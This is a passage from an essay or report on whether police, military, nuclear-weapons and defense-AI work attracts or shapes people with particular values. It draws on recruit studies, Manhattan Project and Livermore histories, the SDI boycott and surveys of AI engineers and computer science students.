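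In the second game, participants watched two strangers play the first game and could spend up to €160 of their own to reward or punish them. Each euro spent raised or lowered one stranger's earnings by €2. Police applicants spent €40.56 on average and high school students €36.26, and the applicants spent more on both rewards and punishments. These gaps are about 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations, similar to the average gap in the American college survey.

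Friebel and colleagues conclude that the German police attract trustworthy people who are willing to enforce norms of cooperation. The evidence has weaknesses. They estimate that only 12% of invited applicants and 21% of invited students took part, and they paid just 15 people in each group, chosen by lottery. Applicants may also have wanted to look honest, although the invitation told them that the researchers were independent of the academy and could not link anyone's decisions to personnel files.

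These results are compatible with the American ones. A recruit can deal honestly with a stranger, pay to punish cheats and also think that courts worry too much about criminals' rights. The countries also differ. Friebel and colleagues cite surveys in which more than 80% of Germans trusted the police, compared with about half of Americans. They expect similar self-selection mainly in democracies where people do not think the government uses the police against them. If they are right, who applies to build surveillance software may depend on what their government is known to do with it.

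### How training and work change recruits

Other Canadian research suggests that people's attitudes change after they join the military. Haley and Sidanius describe a study in which the psychologist Serge Guimond followed future officers through four years at a military college. English-speaking students became more negative about French speakers, immigrants and civilians, and more likely to think it legitimate that English speakers were better off than French speakers.

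In another of Guimond's studies, students at a military college became more conservative over time, and engineering students moved further than those studying the humanities or social sciences. They grew more inclined, for example, to blame poverty on laziness. All of the students were training as officers and had chosen their subjects. Without engineering students from civilian universities for comparison, it is hard to tell whether engineering courses caused the larger shift or whether the people who chose engineering were more receptive to military life.

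*Officers and Civilians* (Garnett, Leuprecht and Caal-Lam, 2025), a later survey consistent with these findings, compared more than 1,000 graduates of Canada's military colleges with the general population. The graduates were slightly more right-leaning than their peers and put more weight on personal than on institutional responsibility. The difference between officers and other Canadians seems modest, whatever its origin.

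Time on the job may shape police recruits' attitudes more than instruction does. Haley and Sidanius report on 412 Australian recruits whose training covered anti-racism and Aboriginal culture. The recruits became less authoritarian during training, but within 12 months of starting work they were more authoritarian and more ethnocentric than before they began. Some of the change in studies like this may come from which recruits leave, but the reversal suggests that an employer cannot count on a course to outweigh recruits' later experience on the job.

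Promotion can have the same effect. After Los Angeles police officers beat the motorist Rodney King in 1991, investigators examined the personnel files of the 44 officers with the most civilian complaints about brutality and improper tactics. Supervisors had given these officers unusually positive performance reviews and were optimistic about their prospects. The files don't cover the officers' political values, but they show that a police force can reward people whose conduct the public complains about.

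### Aversive personality and job interests

Some people suspect that dangerous technology attracts callous or manipulative engineers. Psychologists can examine this by measuring the Dark Factor of Personality, or D, which is a person's tendency to put their own interests above other people's, for instance by cheating or manipulating them. *Aversive Personality and RIASEC Dimensions* (de Hesselle, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2026) related D to six kinds of job interest in samples totaling 8,409 people from Germany, the United States and Denmark.

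People with higher D scores were less interested in social occupations such as teaching and nursing. The correlations ranged from −0.50 to −0.21 across samples, so D accounted for between 4% and 25% of the variation in social interest. The correlations with artistic interests were weaker, from −0.31 to −0.12. Interest in enterprising work, such as management and sales, rose with D in the German samples but not consistently elsewhere.

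Career researchers usually class engineering as a mix of "realistic" work, which is practical and hands-on, and "investigative" work, which is analytical. De Hesselle and colleagues found no consistent, substantial link between D and interest in either kind of work. The University of Copenhagen's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026) mentions one exception, a small positive correlation between D and realistic jobs in Danish employment records. The researchers had not expected it, did not find it in the other countries, and advise against reading much into it.

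This is mild evidence against the idea that engineering itself attracts people with aversive personalities. People who avoid teaching and nursing have to work somewhere, so the average D score across all other occupations may be slightly higher, but there is no sign that they favor technical work in particular. The six categories cannot show whether high-stakes AI attracts such people, because they describe the tasks in a job and not their purpose. An engineer who trains a vision model to find tanks for a drone company would fall into the same category as one who trains it to find tumors for a medical-scan company, so the categories would not reveal any sorting by D between the two companies.

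### From using force to building tools

None of these researchers measured people who write targeting software or build face-recognition systems. Guimond's engineering students come closest, but they were preparing to lead soldiers. How far the findings apply to engineers depends on why people with certain views choose police and military work.

The attraction may be the chance to exercise power personally. Reny and colleagues note that police recruits consistently name power and authority among their important motives, although this research did not ask people in other occupations whether they wanted the same. A police officer can stop, search and arrest people, while Ruth writes code and has no authority over anyone outside her company. If personal power is the main attraction, defense engineers should differ less from other engineers than police officers differ from the public.

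Alternatively, people may be attracted by what the institution does. Someone who thinks criminals get off lightly might want to arrest them or to build the software that identifies them, so sorting could be just as strong among engineers as among officers. The American survey gives this explanation some support. The women in it shared the men's views on crime and military spending but not on gender, which is easier to explain if people choose police work because they agree with its purpose than if they choose it because they like hierarchy in general.

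Questions about defense spending, border control or police powers would therefore probably predict who builds high-stakes AI better than the social dominance scale does. The scale could also mispredict who builds weapons, because, as Zubielevitch and colleagues acknowledge, which occupations count as hierarchy-enhancing depends on the society. For example, an engineer whose small country has been attacked by a larger neighbor could build drones because they believe strong groups should not dominate weak ones.

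Frontier labs are even harder to classify. The New Zealand researchers left out occupations that they could not clearly assign to either category, and work on a general-purpose model that both a welfare office and a police force can use could reasonably be excluded for the same reason. Even ordinary engineering isn't classified consistently. Haley and Sidanius treat it as a hierarchy-enhancing subject in Guimond's research, but at UCLA researchers put only business and economics subjects in that category. Clearview AI is easier to classify because its customers are police forces.

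The evidence on socialization may also apply only partly to engineers. The Australian recruits changed after they began dealing with the public, and few engineers ever meet the people their systems watch or target. But colleagues can shape attitudes without that contact. In a French study that Haley and Sidanius describe, law students endorsed more stereotypes about French Arabs than psychology students did, and the difference largely reflected how tolerant students thought people in their subject were expected to be. Ruth could pick up her team's attitudes in the same way.

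If defense engineers do differ from other engineers, the difference is probably small enough to be hard to detect. A researcher would need about 1,300 defense engineers and 1,300 comparable engineers from other industries to have an 80% chance of finding a gap of 0.11 standard deviations at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For a gap of 0.4, about 100 in each group would be enough. A survey of a few hundred engineers could rule out a gap as large as the one between New Zealand's two groups of occupations, but could easily miss one as small as that between aspiring police officers and their classmates.

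## Why scientists joined and left nuclear weapons work

The scientists who designed nuclear weapons resemble AI engineers more closely than police officers or soldiers do, because they solved technical problems far from anyone their work might kill. They left memoirs, testimony and petitions, and an anthropologist lived among some of them for two years. These records are good evidence of the reasons they gave for their choices. But nobody measured their values before they took the job or compared them with physicists who chose other work, so it is hard to tell whether they were unusual.

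### Why most scientists stayed at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project brought scientists to Los Alamos, a secret laboratory in New Mexico, to design the first atomic bombs. Many came mainly because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. He explained, in remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, that he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

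Almost no scientists left the project on moral grounds once a German bomb was out of the question. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, calls him the only one. Rotblat concluded from conversations before he left and long afterwards that the most common reason for staying was curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought that debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

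His description of the majority deserves some caution. He had left the work himself and published the description four decades later, after his colleagues had had years to settle on reasons they found acceptable. Career worries are embarrassing to admit, so they may have been more common than people told him.

The account is more convincing on how people's reasons for working on a project can change while the staff stays the same. In 1943, many scientists would have said they were working to build the bomb before Germany did. In the summer of 1945, the same people would have said they were working to end the war with Japan or to see whether the bomb worked. Some AI researchers say they joined a frontier lab because a rival would otherwise build advanced AI first, but that answer may not predict what they would do if the rival dropped out.

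Security rules also kept Rotblat's departure from influencing anyone. Intelligence officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. After he showed that parts of it were invented, their chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened him with arrest if he did. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard that he thought the project had lost its justification, and we can't know how many would have agreed.

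### What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war, gave the best-known statement of scientific curiosity as a motive: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with the thing only after they have made it, and that this was how it had gone with the atomic bomb.

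Oppenheimer was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) places the remark on the second day of the 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. One charge concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientific advisers that recommended against an all-out program to build it. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he admitted signing an annex that said such a bomb "should never be produced".

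When President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, nobody knew how to make one. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, said that scientists had no clear technical program to follow, and that new calculations then undermined what optimism there had been. By early 1951 they had found a promising design. Oppenheimer testified that he could hardly imagine his committee's 1949 report having the same tone if its members had known what they learned by 1951.

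This suggests that an elegant solution can weaken a moral objection. If so, engineers are least likely to keep to their stated limits when a project that looked impossible starts to work. However, Oppenheimer was defending himself against suspicions of disloyalty, and it was safer to say that he had doubted the design than that he had objected to the weapon. The annex had rejected the bomb whether or not it would work.

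### Objectors who did not leave

In the last months of the war, the most organized dissent came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. It began after a government committee concluded on June 1, 1945, that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist James Franck then led a group at the laboratory that studied the question.

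Seven scientists completed *The Franck Report* on June 11, 1945: Franck, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. They predicted that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. They opposed a surprise attack on Japan and preferred to demonstrate the weapon first on uninhabited land.

Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start work on the bomb, then drafted a petition to Truman. The first version asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it (Szilard, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). Szilard softened the text to attract more signatures. The final version, dated July 17, had 69 co-signers (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). Like Rotblat, the signers said they had worked on the bomb because they feared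 an atomic attack on the United States. Szilard wrote that Germany's defeat had removed this danger.

Departures understate how many scientists had moral doubts about the bomb. Only one left the project over such doubts, but at least 70 in a single laboratory signed the petition to limit the bomb's use. The petition also undercounts the scientists who wanted limits. Szilard sent copies to Los Alamos and another site, Oak Ridge, but Indiana University reports that telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos had suddenly been prohibited. Some who agreed with him may never have seen the petition, and others may have been afraid to sign.

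### Who worked at Livermore

The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore in California, in 1952. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former antinuclear activist, moved there in 1987 and described its scientists in the book *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He shared houses with laboratory employees, joined their sports teams and went to a different church each Sunday.

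In a 2008 interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson recalled meeting both Democrats and Republicans, although he had expected to find conservatives who feared communist domination. Some of the people he met had protested against the Vietnam War or been active in the civil rights movement. About three-quarters of his interviewees were active Christians, mostly from moderate denominations. McMaster University's summary of his work also lists atheists, Jews, Mormons and three Buddhists.

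Gusterson's sample may include too high a share of Christians, because he met many weapons scientists at church, as he said in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post. He also began with a single contact, whose father gave him the names of five colleagues, who led him to others. Recruiting this way can easily miss loners and anyone out of favor. The sample is still good evidence that Livermore employed people of very different politics, because a few solid examples are enough to show that.

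Most of the scientists were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons. One told Gusterson that he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral. In the wage model's terms, he may have had a strong aversion to immoral work but didn't see nuclear work as immoral. A few evangelical designers felt at ease because they believed their work was part of God's plan to end the world in fire.

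People could have joined the laboratory for ordinary career reasons, without an unusual attitude to war. The scientists shared a view of the alternatives. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, many did not want a university career of low pay, constant grant applications and a fight for tenure, or an industrial job with little freedom to choose their research. The laboratory offered good funding and relative independence. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, gave a blunter explanation in a passage from Gusterson's book reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group. He thought that most employees needed work, were offered a well-paid job and never gave much thought to whether it was moral.

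### How the laboratory changed what worried people

Gusterson argued that the laboratory turned newcomers into weapons scientists and reshaped their fears and pleasures as well as their opinions. This process began with the security clearance, which *Nuclear Rites*, Yee's (1998) review of Gusterson's book, describes as a rite of passage. Once cleared, scientists could not discuss their work at home, so only colleagues could understand their frustrations and successes.

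Designers then competed to get their ideas past review committees and onto the schedule of nuclear tests. In the weeks before a test they worked 70 or 80 hours a week, and some slept in their offices. The explosion took place underground in Nevada, where the designers saw only needles flickering on instruments and, a few hours later, a crater in the desert. Some told Gusterson that they felt empty afterwards. Young scientists served as apprentices until they got a test of their own. That test established them as designers and bound them most tightly to a team.

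The scientists, who did not fear the weapons, worried that aging warheads might fail and that they could not train successors properly after the United States stopped testing in 1992. Gusterson told MIT News that their greatest fear was that their community would disappear.

Most people Gusterson met at the laboratories around 1990 did not know that the United States had committed itself, under Article 6 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to negotiate an end to the arms race. When one warhead designer insisted that no such commitment existed, Gusterson mailed him a copy of the treaty. This lack of knowledge looks like a result of their work, but the American press had reported little about Article 6, and other physicists may have known no more.

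Gusterson had no record of the scientists' fears before they arrived, and he met mostly people who had stayed. Leaving was hard because a scientist might be unable to show other employers years of secret work. MIT News quotes Gusterson as saying that the scientists had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense". The difficulty of leaving would have kept some doubters at the laboratory, so its staff would have held more varied opinions than their willing service suggests.

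Some scientists left despite the attractions of the work. Peter Hagelstein, who designed an X-ray laser for missile defense, resigned from Livermore, sold his house and went into hiding before taking a post at MIT. According to The Scientist's *So They Say*, he gave up work on some of the hardest problems in physics, lavish funding and the comfort of working on a defensive weapon.

### Learning to talk about nuclear war

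Weapons scientists who talked to Gusterson said "devices" rather than "bombs", and described people as "carbonized" rather than "incinerated". They also used birth metaphors, which he suspected were a way of insisting that their work was about life. When he asked, they replied that people use such metaphors for any creative work.

Carol Cohn studied a neighboring profession, the analysts who plan nuclear strategy. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she described attending a summer workshop taught by such analysts in 1984 and then spending a year at their university center. She arrived opposed to their way of thinking and expected them to be cold, but she liked many of them.

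When Cohn asked questions in ordinary English, the analysts treated her as ignorant. She learned their vocabulary, in which "collateral damage" meant dead civilians, and they began to take her seriously. She enjoyed being fluent. But the terms described what happened to weapons, from the position of someone who might use them, and she found it harder and harder to express her own concerns. The vocabulary didn't include the word "peace", and the nearest term was "strategic stability".

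Cohn's account is unusual because she could compare her thinking before and after she entered the field. But she was only one observer, and she was watching herself for this effect. She did not end up supporting nuclear strategy, but the objections she could raise and still get a hearing changed. A team could lose its dissent in this way even if nobody left or changed their mind.

### The Star Wars boycott

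In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Critics called it Star Wars. The program needed university scientists, but in mid-1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, two physicists at Cornell, began asking colleagues to sign a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as Physics Today reported at the time. A similar petition started at the University of Illinois, and the two campaigns merged.

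By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge to boycott Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) research, including majorities in 59 physics departments (Physics Today, *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). In the top 20 departments, 57% of professors signed (Optics & Photonics News, *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*), and at Princeton, 75% of the physics faculty did (NZPA-Reuter, *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*). In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments the campaign reached signed a version of the pledge (Physics Today, *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*).

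Few of these physicists were pacifists. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, respondents opposed deploying SDI by 62% to 23%, but more approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. Sarah Bridger, in a history reviewed in American Scientist's *An Ethical Evolution*, argues that scientists had justified weapons work because it contributed to deterrence, and rejected SDI because it threatened to undermine deterrence. Engineers who refuse one military project may therefore be willing to work on another.

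The research does not appear to have been short of staff. By August 1985, academic scientists had submitted close to 2,000 applications for SDI money. Officials told the Christian Science Monitor that the opposition had not affected their ability to attract talent, and one called the response "overwhelming" (*\`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*). Officials had an interest in saying so, and the number of applications doesn't measure their quality. But money was clearly a constraint. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reports that Congress cut the program's request for 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion.

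The pledge could not have left the program without researchers, because little SDI research was the basic science that universities do. Staff at government and industrial laboratories, unlike university scientists, might have had to resign if they refused SDI money. More than 2,000 current and former laboratory employees instead signed a letter asking Congress to restrain the program, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*. Like the Chicago petitioners, many objected to the policy while continuing to do the work.

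Many professors gave up little by signing the pledge. The signers included Steven Weinberg, a particle theorist, and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, an astrophysicist, neither of whom was an obvious candidate for missile-defense money. The organizers also had a political aim. The American Physical Society's copy of the pledge includes the argument that accepting the money would lend a university's name to the program and help it win support in Congress. If so, refusing could do some good even if someone else took the grant, whereas staying out of the immoral job in the Zurich experiment could not reduce the harm.

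A boycott can change who fills the posts even if none stay empty. Suppose professors in the top 20 departments held the same views as the physicists in the poll, and the 57% who signed all opposed deployment. Out of every 100 professors, 43 would remain available, of whom 23 would favor deployment, 5 would oppose it and 15 would be undecided. Support among potential recruits would rise from 23% to about 53%. The real shift was probably smaller, because some signers would never have applied and some applicants cared only about the funding.

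The Pentagon also had reasons to favor supporters. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told a Senate committee in July 1985 that he was "not particularly interested" in funding researchers who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. If officials applied that preference, employer selection and self-selection would both have favored supporters, and the Pentagon would not have needed to reject critics who had already refused its funding.

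## What engineers say about military and surveillance work

Researchers have mostly studied engineers' views of military AI through questionnaires that nearly everyone ignored. Their results are rougher than those of the Star Wars poll, in which pollsters telephoned randomly chosen physicists. But they include a comparison of engineers inside and outside the defense industry, which is missing from the history of nuclear weapons.

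### Working on Pentagon projects

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to recognize objects in images. Many commentators took this as a sign that the technology industry did not want to work with the military. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) tested that idea in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The title quotes respondents' reasons for and against working on a Pentagon AI project.

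Between March and May 2020, Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills who worked at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas, and 160 replied. Of the 140 who answered a question about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% neutral and just under a quarter negative. With so few answers, chance alone could shift each figure by up to about 8 percentage points. Aiken and colleagues also cite a 2019 BuzzFeed News survey in which 59% of technology workers agreed that their industry should work with the government on military projects, although BuzzFeed published little about how it found the respondents.

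People who said they had worked for an employer with Pentagon funding were more positive than those who had not, especially if they had worked on the funded project themselves. As at Ruth's company, the work may have persuaded them, or they may have sought it out because they already approved. The researchers also looked up which respondents' current employers had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. About 63% of respondents worked for such a company, but their views were no different from those of the other respondents.

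One likely reason is that many engineers don't know who pays for their work. Only 17% of respondents always knew the source of a project's funding, and 31% knew it more than half the time. Engineers who object to military work can't avoid it if they don't recognize it as military. Self-selection should therefore be stronger at a company like Anduril, where everyone knows what the product is for, than at a large software company with a few defense contracts.

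The AI professionals surveyed trusted the military less than the public did. In a 2018 survey, Americans ranked the US military just behind university researchers among the institutions they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. Only a minority of the AI professionals trusted the military to do so, while more than 75% trusted universities and their own employers. A defense company whose engineers trust the military as much as the public does might therefore look unusual only within the technology industry.

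The ratings also differed between parts of the government. Most respondents viewed the Navy favorably. Ratings of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, leaned slightly negative, and the Department of Homeland Security, whose work includes border enforcement, was rated lowest. Surveillance may therefore put off some engineers who accept military work, although respondents could also have been reacting to the immigration policies of the time.

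### Humanitarian and battlefield projects

In an experiment within their survey, Aiken and colleagues had each respondent read about one of five Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid for. Two involved predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, one in the United States and one with allies. Two involved augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, one for US forces and one with allies. The fifth was for the Pentagon's back-office operations.

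Of the 21 people who read about disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of the 19 who read about headsets for US combat. With groups this small, the true gap could be from about 17 to 70 points. Whether allies took part made no significant difference.

The purpose of a project matters to engineers, even when the customer stays the same. But a headset is a mild example of military AI. An engineer might gladly help a soldier see better but refuse to write software that chooses targets, so the share willing to build a targeting system could be well below 42%.

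The most common response to the headset contracts was to avoid working on them. Across all five contracts, very few people said they would resign, threaten to resign or protest publicly. If Ruth's classmate worked at a large software company that won such a contract, they would probably stay and ask for a different project. The company's staff would be as varied as before, but the people designing the headset would be those who wanted the work or didn't mind it. Resignation counts don't measure this sorting within a company, which may affect the product more than sorting between companies does.

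### Reasons for and against

When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason to work on a Pentagon AI project, about 65% of respondents mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and about 40% mentioned research opportunities or funding. But when people chose from a list of benefits, they most often picked interesting problems, followed by access to unique resources. Just under half picked civic duty.

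The list did not include advancing science or doing useful research, which many people had counted as doing good when they answered in their own words. The list may also have reminded them of attractions they had not thought of or had been reluctant to bring up themselves. A defense company could find that its engineers were mainly patriotic or mainly curious, depending on how it phrased the question.

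The most common reason respondents gave against Pentagon work was the risk of causing harm, which 59% cited in their own words. Others disliked bureaucracy, restrictions on publishing or losing control of a project's direction. Those who felt positive about Pentagon work worried more about security clearances and underfunded projects than about how the military would use the results.

People with different views of the Pentagon would also respond to different incentives. Among those who felt positive about it, 40% said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to take part, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Administrative or other non-combat work would make 25% of the positive group and 45% of the negative group more willing. If these answers are a good guide to behavior, a war scare would mostly attract people who already approved of military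 work. A defense company that wanted more skeptics could recruit them for non-combat projects, but they would then have little influence on its weapons.

### Defense contractors and Silicon Valley

The most direct comparison of defense engineers with other engineers is a survey that RAND, a US research organization, published in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. According to Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, 1,178 people took part between December 2020 and April 2021. They worked at three large software companies or at defense contractors, or had graduated from leading computer science departments.

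Respondents said how comfortable they were with different scenarios in which the military used AI. The scenarios differed in how far the system was from the battlefield, how much it could destroy and how closely humans supervised it. In a later comparison of the two surveys, CSET reports that engineers were overwhelmingly comfortable with uses such as auditing finances, assisting in natural disasters and intercepting unmanned weapons. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

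Engineers in all three groups saw similar threats to the United States. In each group, more than 75% regarded China and Russia as serious threats, and more than 66% regarded cyberattacks as a critical threat. Nearly 90% of all participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression.

These similarities are weaker evidence against sorting than they appear. Two groups can both exceed 75% even if one is at 76% and the other at 95%. Nearly everyone agreed about defending allies, so that question could reveal little difference between the groups. Even with a better question, the survey could have missed small differences. If the three groups were equal in size, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is nearly twice the average gap between aspiring police officers and their classmates.

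The two groups differed far more in military service. Almost 20% of the contractors' software engineers had served in the US armed forces, compared with less than 2% of the Silicon Valley respondents. The gap may exist partly because some veterans seek out defense work and partly because contractors prefer people who understand the customer or already hold a security clearance.

Even so, veterans alone would not make the two workforces think very differently. If veterans were half a standard deviation more favorable to military AI than other engineers, raising their share from 2% to 20% would move the average by only 0.18 × 0.5, or 0.09 standard deviations. Veterans could have more influence than this if managers treated them as authorities on what soldiers need.

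The engineers' views on lethal AI would be a better test of sorting. About a third of the Silicon Valley respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to RAND's key findings, which an Argentine military engineering faculty reposted as *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. The findings include no comparable figure for the contractors' engineers, so they do not show whether people who build weapons for a living are more comfortable with lethal uses.

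RAND had planned a broader comparison. In a recruitment plan with the same title as the final report, Ryseff proposed collecting 5,000 completed questionnaires, including 1,000 from software engineers at any kind of company, 1,000 from the general public and 200 from employees of Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies. The key findings cover only three groups and don't report on Palantir separately. Without the broader samples, researchers cannot tell whether the people at contractors or those at Silicon Valley companies are more unusual.

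In February 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. That is close to the 71% of engineers surveyed by RAND who were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and the surveys are five years apart, but it gives no sign that engineers are unusually relaxed about autonomous killing.

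An employer's culture might put people off even if its mission doesn't. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022) analyzed the language of official documents from the Pentagon and software companies. The two cultures differed most in their sense of duty and were also far apart on hierarchy. They were closest on clan culture, in which an organization resembles an extended family, and fairly close on openness to experiment.

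An engineer who dislikes taking orders could therefore avoid Pentagon work without objecting to it morally. But official documents describe the values leaders want to instill, and staff may not share them. The study also compared software companies with the Pentagon itself. A company like Anduril could combine the military's sense of duty with a start-up's informality and attract people whom neither culture alone would attract.

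### Who did not answer

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. CSET puts RAND's response rate at 1.1%, which implies RAND approached roughly 107,000 people to get its 1,178 responses. The same comparison gives 1.4% for CSET's own survey, although Aiken and colleagues reported 4%.

When so few people answer, a small difference in willingness to reply can change the result greatly. Suppose half of Silicon Valley's engineers are uncomfortable with lethal AI but only 0.75% of them reply, compared with 1.5% of the other half. A third of the replies will then come from uncomfortable engineers, which is about what RAND found. In general,

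observed odds = true odds × (response rate of the uncomfortable ÷ response rate of everyone else)

In the example, true odds of 1 to 1 become observed odds of 1 to 2. If uncomfortable engineers were twice as likely to reply, perhaps because they had a complaint, a true share of 20% would also appear as a third. So even if the two response rates differ by no more than a factor of two, RAND's figure could mean that anywhere from a fifth to a half of these engineers are uncomfortable.

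Aiken and colleagues tested whether the topic was discouraging people from responding by removing the references to defense and security from some invitations. The response rate was about the same. But they sent each round of test invitations to about 300 people, which at these rates produces only about ten replies. The two versions could also have attracted people with different opinions at the same rate. The respondents resembled the target group in where they worked and the size of their employers, but this is weak evidence that they shared its politics.

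Academics seem more willing to answer surveys. Aiken and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of machine learning researchers had a 17% response rate, and that 80% of respondents worked in academia. A higher response rate is less useful if it comes from people who are unlikely to build military systems.

Comparing groups removes some of the bias only if the bias is the same in each group. If doubters in every group were half as likely as their colleagues to reply, RAND's figures would all be too low, but the groups would still be in the right order. However, doubters at a defense contractor may have more reason to keep quiet than doubters at Google, because the contractor's whole business depends on the Pentagon. The contractor's staff would then look more united than they are.

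Both surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about advanced AI, but practitioners' views on deploying such systems are weak evidence of why engineers build them.

### What computer science students say

Students looking for a first job are useful to study because employers have had little chance to change them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Most of the results concern the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. The researchers asked about ethics only after asking where people had applied, so that the ethical questions would not influence those answers.

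When students ranked six considerations in choosing a job, ethical concerns came last, with an average rank of 5.01, where 1 is the most important. Pay came first (2.31), followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). The low rank does not necessarily mean that students were indifferent to ethics, since a student who would never build a weapon could still rank ethics below pay if few of the available jobs involved weapons.

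Of the students, 48% had no concern about an employer using their work for military purposes, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Men were more likely than other students to have no concern (58% compared with 30%).

The students believed they were more concerned than their peers. Thirty percent were concerned about military use, but the students estimated that only 17% of their field was. The gap was wider for surveillance. About 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but the students estimated that only about 1% of their field was.

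Such misjudgments could make a workforce seem more united than it is. A new engineer who thinks almost nobody else objects has little reason to speak up, and colleagues who share the objection may read the silence as agreement. Most professionals in the CSET survey said their colleagues tended to agree about the implications of their work, but the students' estimates suggest that these impressions can be wrong.

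However, the students may have judged their field correctly. Abdalla and colleagues recruited through professors, university departments and Reddit forums, and note that people who complete unpaid surveys are often more socially engaged than average. If unconcerned students ignored the survey, the true share of students who worry about military use could be close to 17%.

### How students justify their applications

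About 65% of the students had applied to at least one of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Students who had voiced a concern about a type of conduct and had also applied to a company with a record of it were shown examples and asked for their thoughts.

Some of the answers illustrate moral disengagement, which is reasoning that lets people act against their own standards without guilt. The psychologist Albert Bandura described several forms of it, such as presenting harmful conduct as moral, shifting responsibility to someone else or playing down the harm. Abdalla and colleagues classified the explanations of 18% of respondents this way, the largest share of any category.

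One student played down the harm of mass data collection by asking "what's the worst they could do to me?" Others held managers responsible or hoped that legislators would deal with the problem. Students who worried about technology's effects on mental health often said that users needed more self-control. Students also commonly argued that the company would hire someone else, perhaps abroad and for less money.

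This last argument may be true, as it was in the second Zurich experiment, so it is not always an excuse. It becomes moral disengagement when a student uses it to avoid feeling responsible for work they believe is wrong no matter who does it. A single written answer rarely shows whether a student is doing this.

Like Ruth, some of the untroubled students approved of the work. They were not morally disengaged, because the work did not violate their own standards. Some said they would be honored to serve their country, and one wrote that "spying on others is a patriotic duty" but that spying on Americans was unacceptable. If an employer wanted staff who would question a surveillance system, an ethics course about excuses would do little for people like these, who had never felt they needed an excuse.

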